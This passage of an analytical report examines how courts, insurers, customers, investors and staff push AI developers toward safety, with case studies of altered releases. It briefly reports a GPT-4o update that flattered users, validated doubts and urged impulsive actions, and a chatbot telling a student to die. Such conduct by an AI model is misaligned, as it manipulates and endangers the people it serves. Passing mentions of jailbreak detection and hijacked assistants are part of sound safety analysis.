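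Proof becomes harder still when a user harms somebody else. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A court would face the same difficulty if a criminal used a frontier model to attack a power company, and it might also have to work out how much that model contributed if he had used two other models and a public manual. But a developer could hardly call such an attack unforeseeable if its own safety framework lists it as a danger.

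A California law of 2025 removes one defence, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still dispute cause and foreseeability.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has made some claims easier. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, which settles one of the questions in the Garcia case for the EU. Claimants don't have to prove fault. They can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. The directive exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

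It also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, or if its product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court must presume that the product was defective. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions. The lower standard could help claimants a lot in countries such as Germany, where civil courts normally require near certainty.

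If a biased hiring tool rejects a job applicant, the directive doesn't help her, because it doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial loss. The European Commission's proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 might have helped her. It would have made claims under national fault-based law easier to bring by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in July 2025, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

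CSIS expects little from the surviving directive, since its 1985 predecessor produced few cases. It quotes the law professor Andrea Bertolini, who thinks the reform leaves the old law's main limitations intact. This view may be too pessimistic, because the new rules on disclosure and presumptions address much of what made such cases hard to win. But lawsuits will still be expensive and will seldom be worthwhile for someone with a small injury.

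### How an insurer can regulate

When a company buys liability insurance, the insurer takes on part of the expected cost of claims against the company, and so has a reason to care how it behaves. Suppose a hospital wants cover for a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines. The insurer can charge less if a pharmacist reviews the answers, or make that review a condition of the policy, so that the hospital loses its cover if it drops the review. The insurer can also send someone to test the chatbot, or refuse to insure it.

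Insurers have used these powers before. Fire insurers founded the US National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and states and cities still turn its model codes into law. Car insurers pay for the crash tests that have influenced car design for decades. Refusing to insure an activity can be as effective as banning it. In 2012, US and European sanctions denied tankers carrying Iranian oil the insurance that nearly all major oil ports require, and Iran's exports fell sharply.

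The hospital's insurer has to know whether the pharmacist reads the chatbot's answers. If it can't find out, the hospital may stop paying for the review once it is insured, a problem called moral hazard. Hospitals with the worst chatbots will also be the most eager to buy insurance, which is called adverse selection. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 participants about AI and acknowledged that most answers reflected opinions rather than data.

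Insurers also face the risk that one model's failure will harm many customers at once. If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with an independent 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, it pays about $10 million a year and rarely more than $20 million. If the customers instead all use the same language model and it fails for everyone at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but it comes from a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. That payout might bankrupt an insurer that could comfortably cover independent losses.

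### Verisk's exclusion forms

Verisk, a US company, writes standard policy wording for insurers through its Insurance Services Office. In January 2026 it introduced three optional forms that exclude generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover that most businesses buy.

| Form | Policy it changes | Harm it excludes if it arises from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation |
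| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

The forms define generative AI broadly, as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses such as text, images or code. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for other kinds of policy, including those that protect directors. It applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if a claimant merely alleges that AI was involved.

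It is still unclear how many policies contain these exclusions. CSIS counts more than 60 insurance groups that applied to state regulators in 2026 to use AI exclusions, and cites a report that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. But approval only gives an insurer the option, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. In July, one of the people who wrote the Verisk forms told Insurance Journal (*Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026) that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. George Lewin-Smith had predicted that 95% would adopt them immediately, according to Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells alternative coverage.

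An exclusion like this discourages companies from using AI but gives them little reason to use it safely, because a hospital with a safe chatbot loses the same cover as a hospital with an unsafe one. The hospital also can't easily pass its losses on to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the hospital paid $200,000 in that period and lost $5 million, it could recover at most 4% of its loss from OpenAI. An injured patient could still sue OpenAI directly, because the patient never agreed to those terms.

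Frontier developers themselves have trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had coverage of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, which would pay for at most 15% of a $2 billion disaster. CSIS reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have both explored insuring themselves through a subsidiary. A developer that does this keeps its own money at stake, but it has no outside insurer with a reason to inspect its work.

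An insurance policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it, which insurers call "silent" cover. A July 2026 report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a specialist insurer, put more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in this category. Policyholders may find out only in court whether they are covered. In February a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that it had negligently designed its social networks to be addictive. Insurers of chatbot companies could try the same argument.

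### Policies that cover AI

Some insurers sell cover for AI, but they differ widely in how closely they examine the product. Since 2018, Munich Re has offered a policy that pays out if an AI system misses a performance target agreed in advance with the customer, such as a maximum error rate. The insurer has to examine the system before it can set a sensible price.

AIUC requires customers to meet its own standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and has outside evaluators test them every quarter. These evaluations are closer to a product test than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit is. AIUC insures each customer for up to $50 million. Its customers include ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices.

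Testudo covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, including for injuries caused by relying on the AI's output. It doesn't yet insure developers of generative AI. Big "I", an association of insurance agents, lists the absence of "invasive, time-consuming audits" among the product's features, but an insurer that doesn't inspect its customers can't easily reward those that take more care.

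### Evidence from cyber insurance

Many in the insurance industry expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. Insurers began selling narrow cyber policies in the late 1990s, then gradually excluded digital losses from ordinary policies while a separate cyber market grew. That market took about 20 years to mature.

Cyber insurance succeeded as a business, but it largely failed to improve security, according to a 2025 study by legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff, which CSIS summarises. They found that insurers competed on price and breadth of cover rather than security, set shallow requirements and enforced them inconsistently. Insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably financed the criminals attacking their customers.

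CSIS credits cyber insurers with determining what corporate security looked like in practice, but then largely accepts the finding that they priced risk without reducing it much. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the second, which is backed by a named study, is more convincing. CSIS argues that AI insurance could do better if insurers had shared data on incidents and reliable ways of checking what their customers do. That is plausible, since building codes and crash tests gave older insurers something definite to check. But competition could still push AI insurers to ask fewer questions, as Testudo's selling point suggests.

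To improve the checking, CSIS wants governments to license independent organisations that verify AI systems. Fathom, the nonprofit that developed the idea, sponsored the CSIS study. Connecticut will start a pilot in July 2027 with up to five of these organisations, and courts there will be able to take a successful verification into account. A bill in Ohio would go further and presume that a verified developer is not liable for the kinds of harm the check covered. If the checks were poor, that presumption would take away an injured person's best remedy and give them little in return.

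### Compulsory cover and a government backstop

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants governments to make AI companies buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. In the earlier example, the developer with $500 million would have to insure the whole $2 billion, and its insurer would charge at least $20 million for the risk. If the insurer could confirm that the developer had taken the $10 million precautions, it could remove that charge, and the developer would save $10 million overall. If the insurer couldn't check, it would have to charge the same with or without the precautions, so the developer would again have little reason to take them.

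In practice, nobody may be willing to sell the required cover. If OpenAI could find only $300 million of cover, a law that demanded $2 billion might amount to a ban on frontier development. Some people would welcome a ban, but legislators should decide on one openly rather than leave the decision to unelected underwriters.

Governments have often dealt with uninsurable risks by promising to pay for the largest losses. The US did this for nuclear power in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002. The AIUC report outlines a version for AI in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry-funded pool would pay the next few tens of billions. CSIS recommends preparing a backstop of this kind, in which the government would pay only for losses beyond the pool.

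Critics of the terrorism scheme say that it works as a subsidy and encourages carelessness. The arithmetic supports them, because if a government covered all losses above $500 million without charge, even a developer rich enough to pay the whole $2 billion would save only $5 million by taking the precautions. An industry pool limits this problem. The other developers would have to pay for one company's disaster, so they would want to know how it trains and tests its models. US nuclear operators had a similar reason to inspect one another's plants.

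A nuclear accident also happens at one of about a hundred known sites, but a faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once. Lawmakers would have to specify in advance which losses count as a single AI catastrophe and who decides. After the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers spent years in court over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses.

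Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey doubt that AI needs special treatment. They argued in May 2026 that ordinary policies were already paying some AI claims and that a dedicated market would develop, as one did for cyber risks. They may be right about ordinary business losses, for which specialist insurance already exists. But a $50 million policy would do much less to deter a developer from risking a $2 billion disaster.

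## Do customers, investors, staff and the public reward safer developers?

Customers, investors, employees and the public can penalise a developer for carelessness, as courts and insurers can. So far they have reacted mainly to things they can easily see, such as whom a developer sells to. In early 2026 Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not drop two limits on the use of its models, and millions of consumers signed up for its app within days. There is much less evidence that anyone rewards a developer for testing a model more thoroughly. Competition can also push developers to take fewer precautions.

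### What buyers ask for

An employer that buys a hiring tool can use the contract to demand bias test results, prompt notice of failures and the right to audit the developer. If the developer refuses, the employer can buy from someone else, without having to win a lawsuit or wait for a regulator. But the employer has to be able to tell a safe tool from an unsafe one. If it can't, it will offer both developers the same price, and the careful one will get no return on what it spent on testing. Some buyers therefore ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, although the certificate covers the developer's processes rather than the tool.

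Governments publish more of their purchasing terms than companies do. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to assess its effects on people. The European Commission offers public buyers voluntary model clauses on matters such as risk management and human oversight. Governments also use their buying power for other aims. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, directed agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Terms like these mostly concern how an agency will use a system, so they give a frontier developer little reason to check whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

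Private contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a developer won or lost a sale because of its safety record. In its unusually public dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's position has some merit, because elected governments, not suppliers, normally decide what an army may do. But a company can decline to sell something, and the law may not yet address the surveillance that AI makes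 possible.

The talks failed, and Anthropic lost the contract on 27 February 2026. On the same day, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Claude in the Pentagon's classified systems. The government also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which restricts defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic lost big partnerships with such contractors.

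The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, so Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing military tasks. Other developers may conclude that setting firm limits on use could lose a supplier more than one contract.

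Consumers reacted the other way. On 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced its deal, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% from the day before, according to data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026). Republic World (2026) reported that ChatGPT's downloads fell 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, while Claude's rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday. Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. Anthropic said that, as of 6 March, more than a million people had signed up each day that week.

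These figures probably overstate the effect of the dispute. An increase of 295% means nearly four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but it doesn't show what share of ChatGPT's users left. Claude was also climbing the app rankings before the dispute peaked. It ranked 131st in Apple's US app store at the end of January and was in or near the top 20 for much of February, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Claude climbs to No. 1 on App Store*. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* dates the rise to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Still, Claude went from sixth place to first in the few days when the dispute peaked, and the advertisements can hardly explain a jump in ChatGPT uninstalls three weeks later.

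The new users could in principle have made up for the lost contract. At $20 a month, Anthropic would need about 833,000 people to subscribe for a year to take in $200 million. If a million people signed up each day for a week, about one in eight would have to subscribe. Most people use the free version, though, and the figures don't measure how many newcomers stayed.

OpenAI later published additional contract language under which its systems will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and will not be used for unconstrained monitoring of Americans' private information. The timing suggests that the backlash had some influence. However, the weapons clause applies only where law or policy requires human control, so it is weaker than what Anthropic had asked for.

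### What investors see

Investors can sell their shares, vote against management or demand that a company disclose more about its risks. They have little public leverage over OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not listed on a stock exchange. At Alphabet and Meta, the founders hold most of the votes, so a shareholder proposal can fail even if nearly all other shareholders support it.

The shareholder proposals on AI with the most support have gone to companies that are not frontier developers. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation, asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI and what ethical guidelines they follow. The proposals failed, with 37.5% of the vote at Apple and 43% at Netflix, but boards rarely ignore that much support completely.

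Companies listed in the United States must also disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The share of S&P 500 companies that name AI as such a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these warnings match the harm that AI does. It sorts 1,901 incidents involving listed companies by type of risk and checks whether the company mentioned that type in its filings before the incident or in the first filing after it.

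For half of the incidents, the company had done neither. Filings covered the type of risk in 67% of system failures, such as crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. For example, Alphabet's filings warned of the type of risk behind an incident in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the type behind changes to Google's search that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. A company can be sued by a student's family, but it rarely loses money over damage to a country's press.

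Coverage has improved, and companies missed only 26% of incidents in the first half of 2026. But the test is lenient, because a general sentence about the type of risk counts as coverage. Only about 1% of incidents led a company to expand its existing warning with details of the incident. British filings are similarly general. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) found that 68.6% of FTSE 100 companies' annual reports for 2025 mentioned AI risk, but it could confirm only five passages, in four reports, that described harm AI had already caused.

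Disclosure can make companies safer if it is specific enough. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study of US mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Investors can compare the numbers in a mine's safety record with last year's or a competitor's, which they can't do with a statement that AI "may produce errors".

### Share prices after AI incidents

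Investors might punish a company even if its filings are vague. Researchers look for this by comparing a share's actual return with the return they would expect from the movement of the whole market:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share falls by 3% on a day when the market's movement predicts a fall of 1%, its abnormal return is −2%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over several days to estimate what the news cost shareholders.

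The results for AI are inconsistent. Chinchankar (2022), in *The Ethics of Biased Artificial Intelligence*, examined news about biased AI at ten large US technology companies and found no consistent, statistically significant fall. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average loss of 21% at five US financial firms. With only five firms, one or two collapses for other reasons could produce an average that large.

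Investors could be punishing AI incidents quite severely without these studies detecting it. There is more data on cyberattacks. *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (2024) estimated that they reduced a company's market value by about 0.89% on average, though this was no longer statistically significant after a correction to the method. For a company worth $2 trillion, a 0.89% loss is nearly $18 billion. By comparison, the maximum fine under the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be $12 billion for a company with $400 billion in annual revenue.

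There is somewhat better evidence that investors care about a company's general reputation for handling social risks. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) compared companies by their environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, low-scoring companies did 4 percentage points worse than high-scoring ones, mostly because of differences in areas such as data privacy. But this is only one event, and an ESG score is weak evidence of whether a developer tests its models for dangerous abilities.

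### Staff who object or leave

Few people know how to train a frontier model, and rival companies are eager to hire them. A developer that loses its researchers may fall behind, so it has reason to listen to them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

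Staff pressure doesn't always favour caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Many employees owned shares that would have lost value if the company had collapsed, so they had a financial as well as a personal reason to want him back.

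Individual departures have changed less, but they give outsiders information. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Journalists then revealed that OpenAI could cancel the shares of former employees who criticised it, and the company dropped that condition. In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. California has since given some safety staff legal protection when they report dangers.

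OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows why such protection may resolve little. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some material may have reached an outside safety organisation. A week later OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, citing its rules on sensitive information, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust".

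Korbak said OpenAI had objected to his contacts with METR. Chan said Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In a letter to the company's oversight bodies, they warned that the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors into the company.

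OpenAI denies that safety concerns were the reason. A company needs to protect details that could help someone steal a model or break into its systems, and a well-meaning researcher can mishandle them. OpenAI also named METR as one of its first embedded assessors the following month, which is some evidence that it didn't want to end METR's access. But until OpenAI says which rule the three broke, their colleagues won't know what they can safely share.

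### What people say and what they use

Public opinion favours slower AI development, at least in the United States. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of American adults thought development was too fast and only 8% thought it was too slow. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, according to Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026). But that same month OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users worldwide, up from just over 800 million the previous October, so the boycott in February evidently did it little lasting damage.

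People can worry about AI and still use it without being hypocrites. Someone who stops using AI gives up a useful tool today, but her decision has almost no effect on the risk from future models. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude spends a few minutes and gives up little. Public worry is therefore more likely to influence developers when a company people trust more offers a similar product, or when voters take their concerns to politicians, who can impose a rule on every company at once.

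### The race model

A developer that slows down alone may lose its lead while the danger from its competitors remains, so several developers have made their safety pledges depend on what competitors do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

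A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now runs the extra risk for nothing. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

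(*s* × *e*) / μ = 1 / *n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1

With μ = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams would both choose complete safety. Five teams would each choose *s* = 0.4, giving a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making a victory dangerous. The model has other formulas for the risk when teams know more.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
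|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities adds danger because teams can see when cutting precautions will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to stay in the race. If every team's capability is public, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. At *e* = 1, a team that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, because if it took more precautions, the second team could overtake it by dropping its own.

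The percentages depend on the chosen values of μ and *e* and are not forecasts. The results also have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than the speed gained from risk-taking, because the winner is then likely to be capable enough to take precautions and still win.

### What would weaken the race

The model assumes that the first team to finish takes the whole prize, that only its AI can cause a disaster, and that the highest score always wins, however narrow the lead. Real developers release one AI system after another and share the market, and a company in third place can also cause harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, adds luck to the model, so that a small lead no longer guarantees victory. In this version, information about rivals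 can reduce the risk as well as increase it, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a recent model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies face a shared risk of disaster and find it harder to slow down together if they can hide their capabilities. The two results apply to different situations. Knowing that a rival is close behind is dangerous for a company that expects no restraint from it, but two companies that have agreed to limits need to know whether the other is keeping them.

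Some experimental evidence suggests that people take risks because their rivals do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants raced in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or one and a half steps while adding to the chance of a setback at the end. The researchers expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% instead of 60%, but found no significant difference. The opponent mattered more. In the study's fullest statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just made one, and players who were behind tended to take more risks.

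Another experiment should test these patterns, because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed. The setback in the experiment also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

Customers could change the incentives if they could see how careful each developer is. If they rewarded precautions with enough extra business to make up for half of the speed lost, the score in Armstrong and colleagues' model would become *c* − *s*/2, and a team would gain half as much by cutting safety. With five teams that know nothing about capabilities, the safety level would double to 0.8 and the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 20%. Halving the enmity between teams would have the same effect.

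In February 2026 consumers could learn from a headline which company had accepted the Pentagon's terms, but a headline can't show them how well a developer protects its model's weights or whether it gave its testers enough time. To reward good security and testing, consumers would need comparable results from evaluators with similar access to every developer's models.

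## When has any of this changed a release?

Since 2023, developers have held back, altered or withdrawn about a dozen prominent AI products under outside pressure or their own safety rules. The evidence of cause is clearest when a government ordered the change. Most of the other cases have more than one plausible explanation, and outsiders often have to rely on the developer's account.

### How to attribute a change

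To attribute a change to one mechanism, an investigator needs to know what the developer had planned, what it did instead and which pressures came before the change, since later ones can't have caused it. The investigator also looks for other explanations, such as a shortage of chips or an unfinished feature. A comparison helps most, for instance with a country where the developer didn't face that pressure. If the developer made the same change there, something else was probably the cause.

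The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 is one of the few cases that clearly pass these tests. Anthropic switched the model off within hours of the government's letter.

### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off before the launch, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests looked good. It began restoring the earlier version on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even three days exposed many people to the new version.

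Public complaints preceded the withdrawal. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, as well as criticism from AI experts and former executives. The EU's duties for general-purpose models and the first lawsuit by a family over GPT-4o both came in August, too late to explain the withdrawal. OpenAI's safety framework doesn't explain it either, because its thresholds concern dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

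The complaints may not have been decisive, since OpenAI also monitors new models itself. OpenAI had a commercial reason to act, because a fawning assistant is a worse product. Withdrawal was also easy, because the old version was ready and OpenAI ran the model on its own servers. Marketing AI Institute notes that a developer can't roll back an open-source model this way. It also lists OpenAI's pledge to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, which could matter more than the withdrawal if OpenAI keeps it.

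### Stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with safeguards that its earlier models had lacked. Anthropic's safety framework at the time required a stricter standard, ASL-3, for any model that had reached certain capability thresholds or that the company could not yet confirm was sufficiently far below them. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed these protections, so it applied them as a precaution.

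The new safeguards included classifiers that block dangerous requests in real time and more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks afterwards. Crouse (2025) explains in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that Anthropic also limited outbound traffic, which makes it harder for a thief to copy all the model's weights.

Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's previous model, did not require ASL-3, and Anthropic released it under the lower standard. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company started work on the stricter standard before Opus 4 because it expected a model to need it soon. The framework therefore seems to have made Anthropic prepare early, which is more useful than a rule that staff first check just before a launch.

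Anthropic wrote the framework because it already worried about weapons, so it might have built the classifiers anyway. The framework's clearest contribution was its rule for doubtful cases. Without that rule, a developer could have treated the same inconclusive tests as permission to wait before adding classifiers. No public evidence shows that the rule delayed the release, and Anthropic had narrowed the security part of ASL-3 eight days before it. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier commitment with this release or had only changed it.

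### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, but did not put it on general sale. It gave access to companies and other organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software. Build Fast with AI's *Claude Mythos* (2026) puts the number of organisations at about 50. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, the first it had published without selling the model, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

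Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos because the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The software developer Willison (2026) accepted this reason in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

No known rule required the restriction. Anthropic's framework has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, and according to Build Fast with AI, the White House became interested in checking models before release in the weeks after the announcement. European officials wanted more access to Mythos, and LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the EU was still pressing Anthropic for it in May.

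The main gap in the evidence is that outsiders don't know what Anthropic originally planned. A leak had revealed the model on 26 March, but Anthropic had not announced a general release, so outsiders can't tell whether it cancelled one. It may also have limited access because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or because a model that is too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. The vulnerabilities make Anthropic's explanation credible, but they don't show that it was the only reason.

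The restriction was more like a delay than a cancellation. The vendor WaveSpeedAI quotes Anthropic as saying it did not plan to release this model widely but eventually wanted users to deploy models of its class safely. Nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards. Its successor, Fable 5.1, declines high-risk cybersecurity requests or passes them to Claude Opus models, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

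### Character.AI and minors

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats with its characters for users under 18 by 25 November and limit their chat time until then. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reports that the decision followed growing pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits.

But the company had kept these chats open to teenagers for a year after Megan Garcia sued, and for five months after the judge let her case proceed. Other pressures came closer to the announcement. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, began questioning companies that offer companion chatbots. On 28 October, two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

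The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. As a defendant, it had reason not to credit the lawsuits, because doing so could look like an admission. The suits probably still mattered a great deal, since they brought the deaths to politicians' attention, so it makes little sense to credit the courts or the politicians alone.

The new rule depends on the company identifying minors, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports questions about how it would check ages. Teenagers could also keep using a version of the service with restricted chat features, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethics professor warned that teenagers who lost an AI companion too quickly might harm themselves.

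### Products that Europeans get late

Rules can also keep useful products from people. On 8 June 2026, Apple said it would not bring Siri AI, its new assistant, to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), Apple blames the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law for the largest online platforms. The act requires Apple to let other companies' products use the same iPhone features as Apple's own products do.

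Siri AI can act across a user's apps, so Apple would have to let rival assistants do the same. Apple argues that attackers can hijack such assistants to steal passwords and photos. It designed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, through which rivals would reach these features. Apple proposed to launch Siri AI while introducing the intermediary over 18 months, but the Commission refused.

The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* replies that nothing in the act prohibits Siri AI and that Apple chose to withhold it. It describes Apple's plan as a request for an exemption of at least 18 months, which could have entrenched Apple in a new market. The act does allow security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate, so much of the dispute is about how much protection rival assistants need. The Commission refused a request for its correspondence with Apple, *DMA compliance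 assessment of Apple's "Siri AI"*, so outsiders can't examine the negotiations.

Apple did plan to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. Privacy law and the AI Act apply to Macs too, but the Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA and not the Mac's. The DMA is therefore very likely why Apple treated the Mac differently. This comparison can't show whether Apple was unable to comply or preferred not to, since the result would be the same either way.

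Companies may have delayed some releases as a bargaining tactic. CEPA, a think tank that works on relations between the US and Europe, found that many European policymakers suspected American companies of slowing launches to undermine the rules, while the companies said they were being prudent. Fortune (2025) reports that in September 2025 Apple asked the EU to repeal the Digital Markets Act, citing the late arrival of live translation on AirPods.

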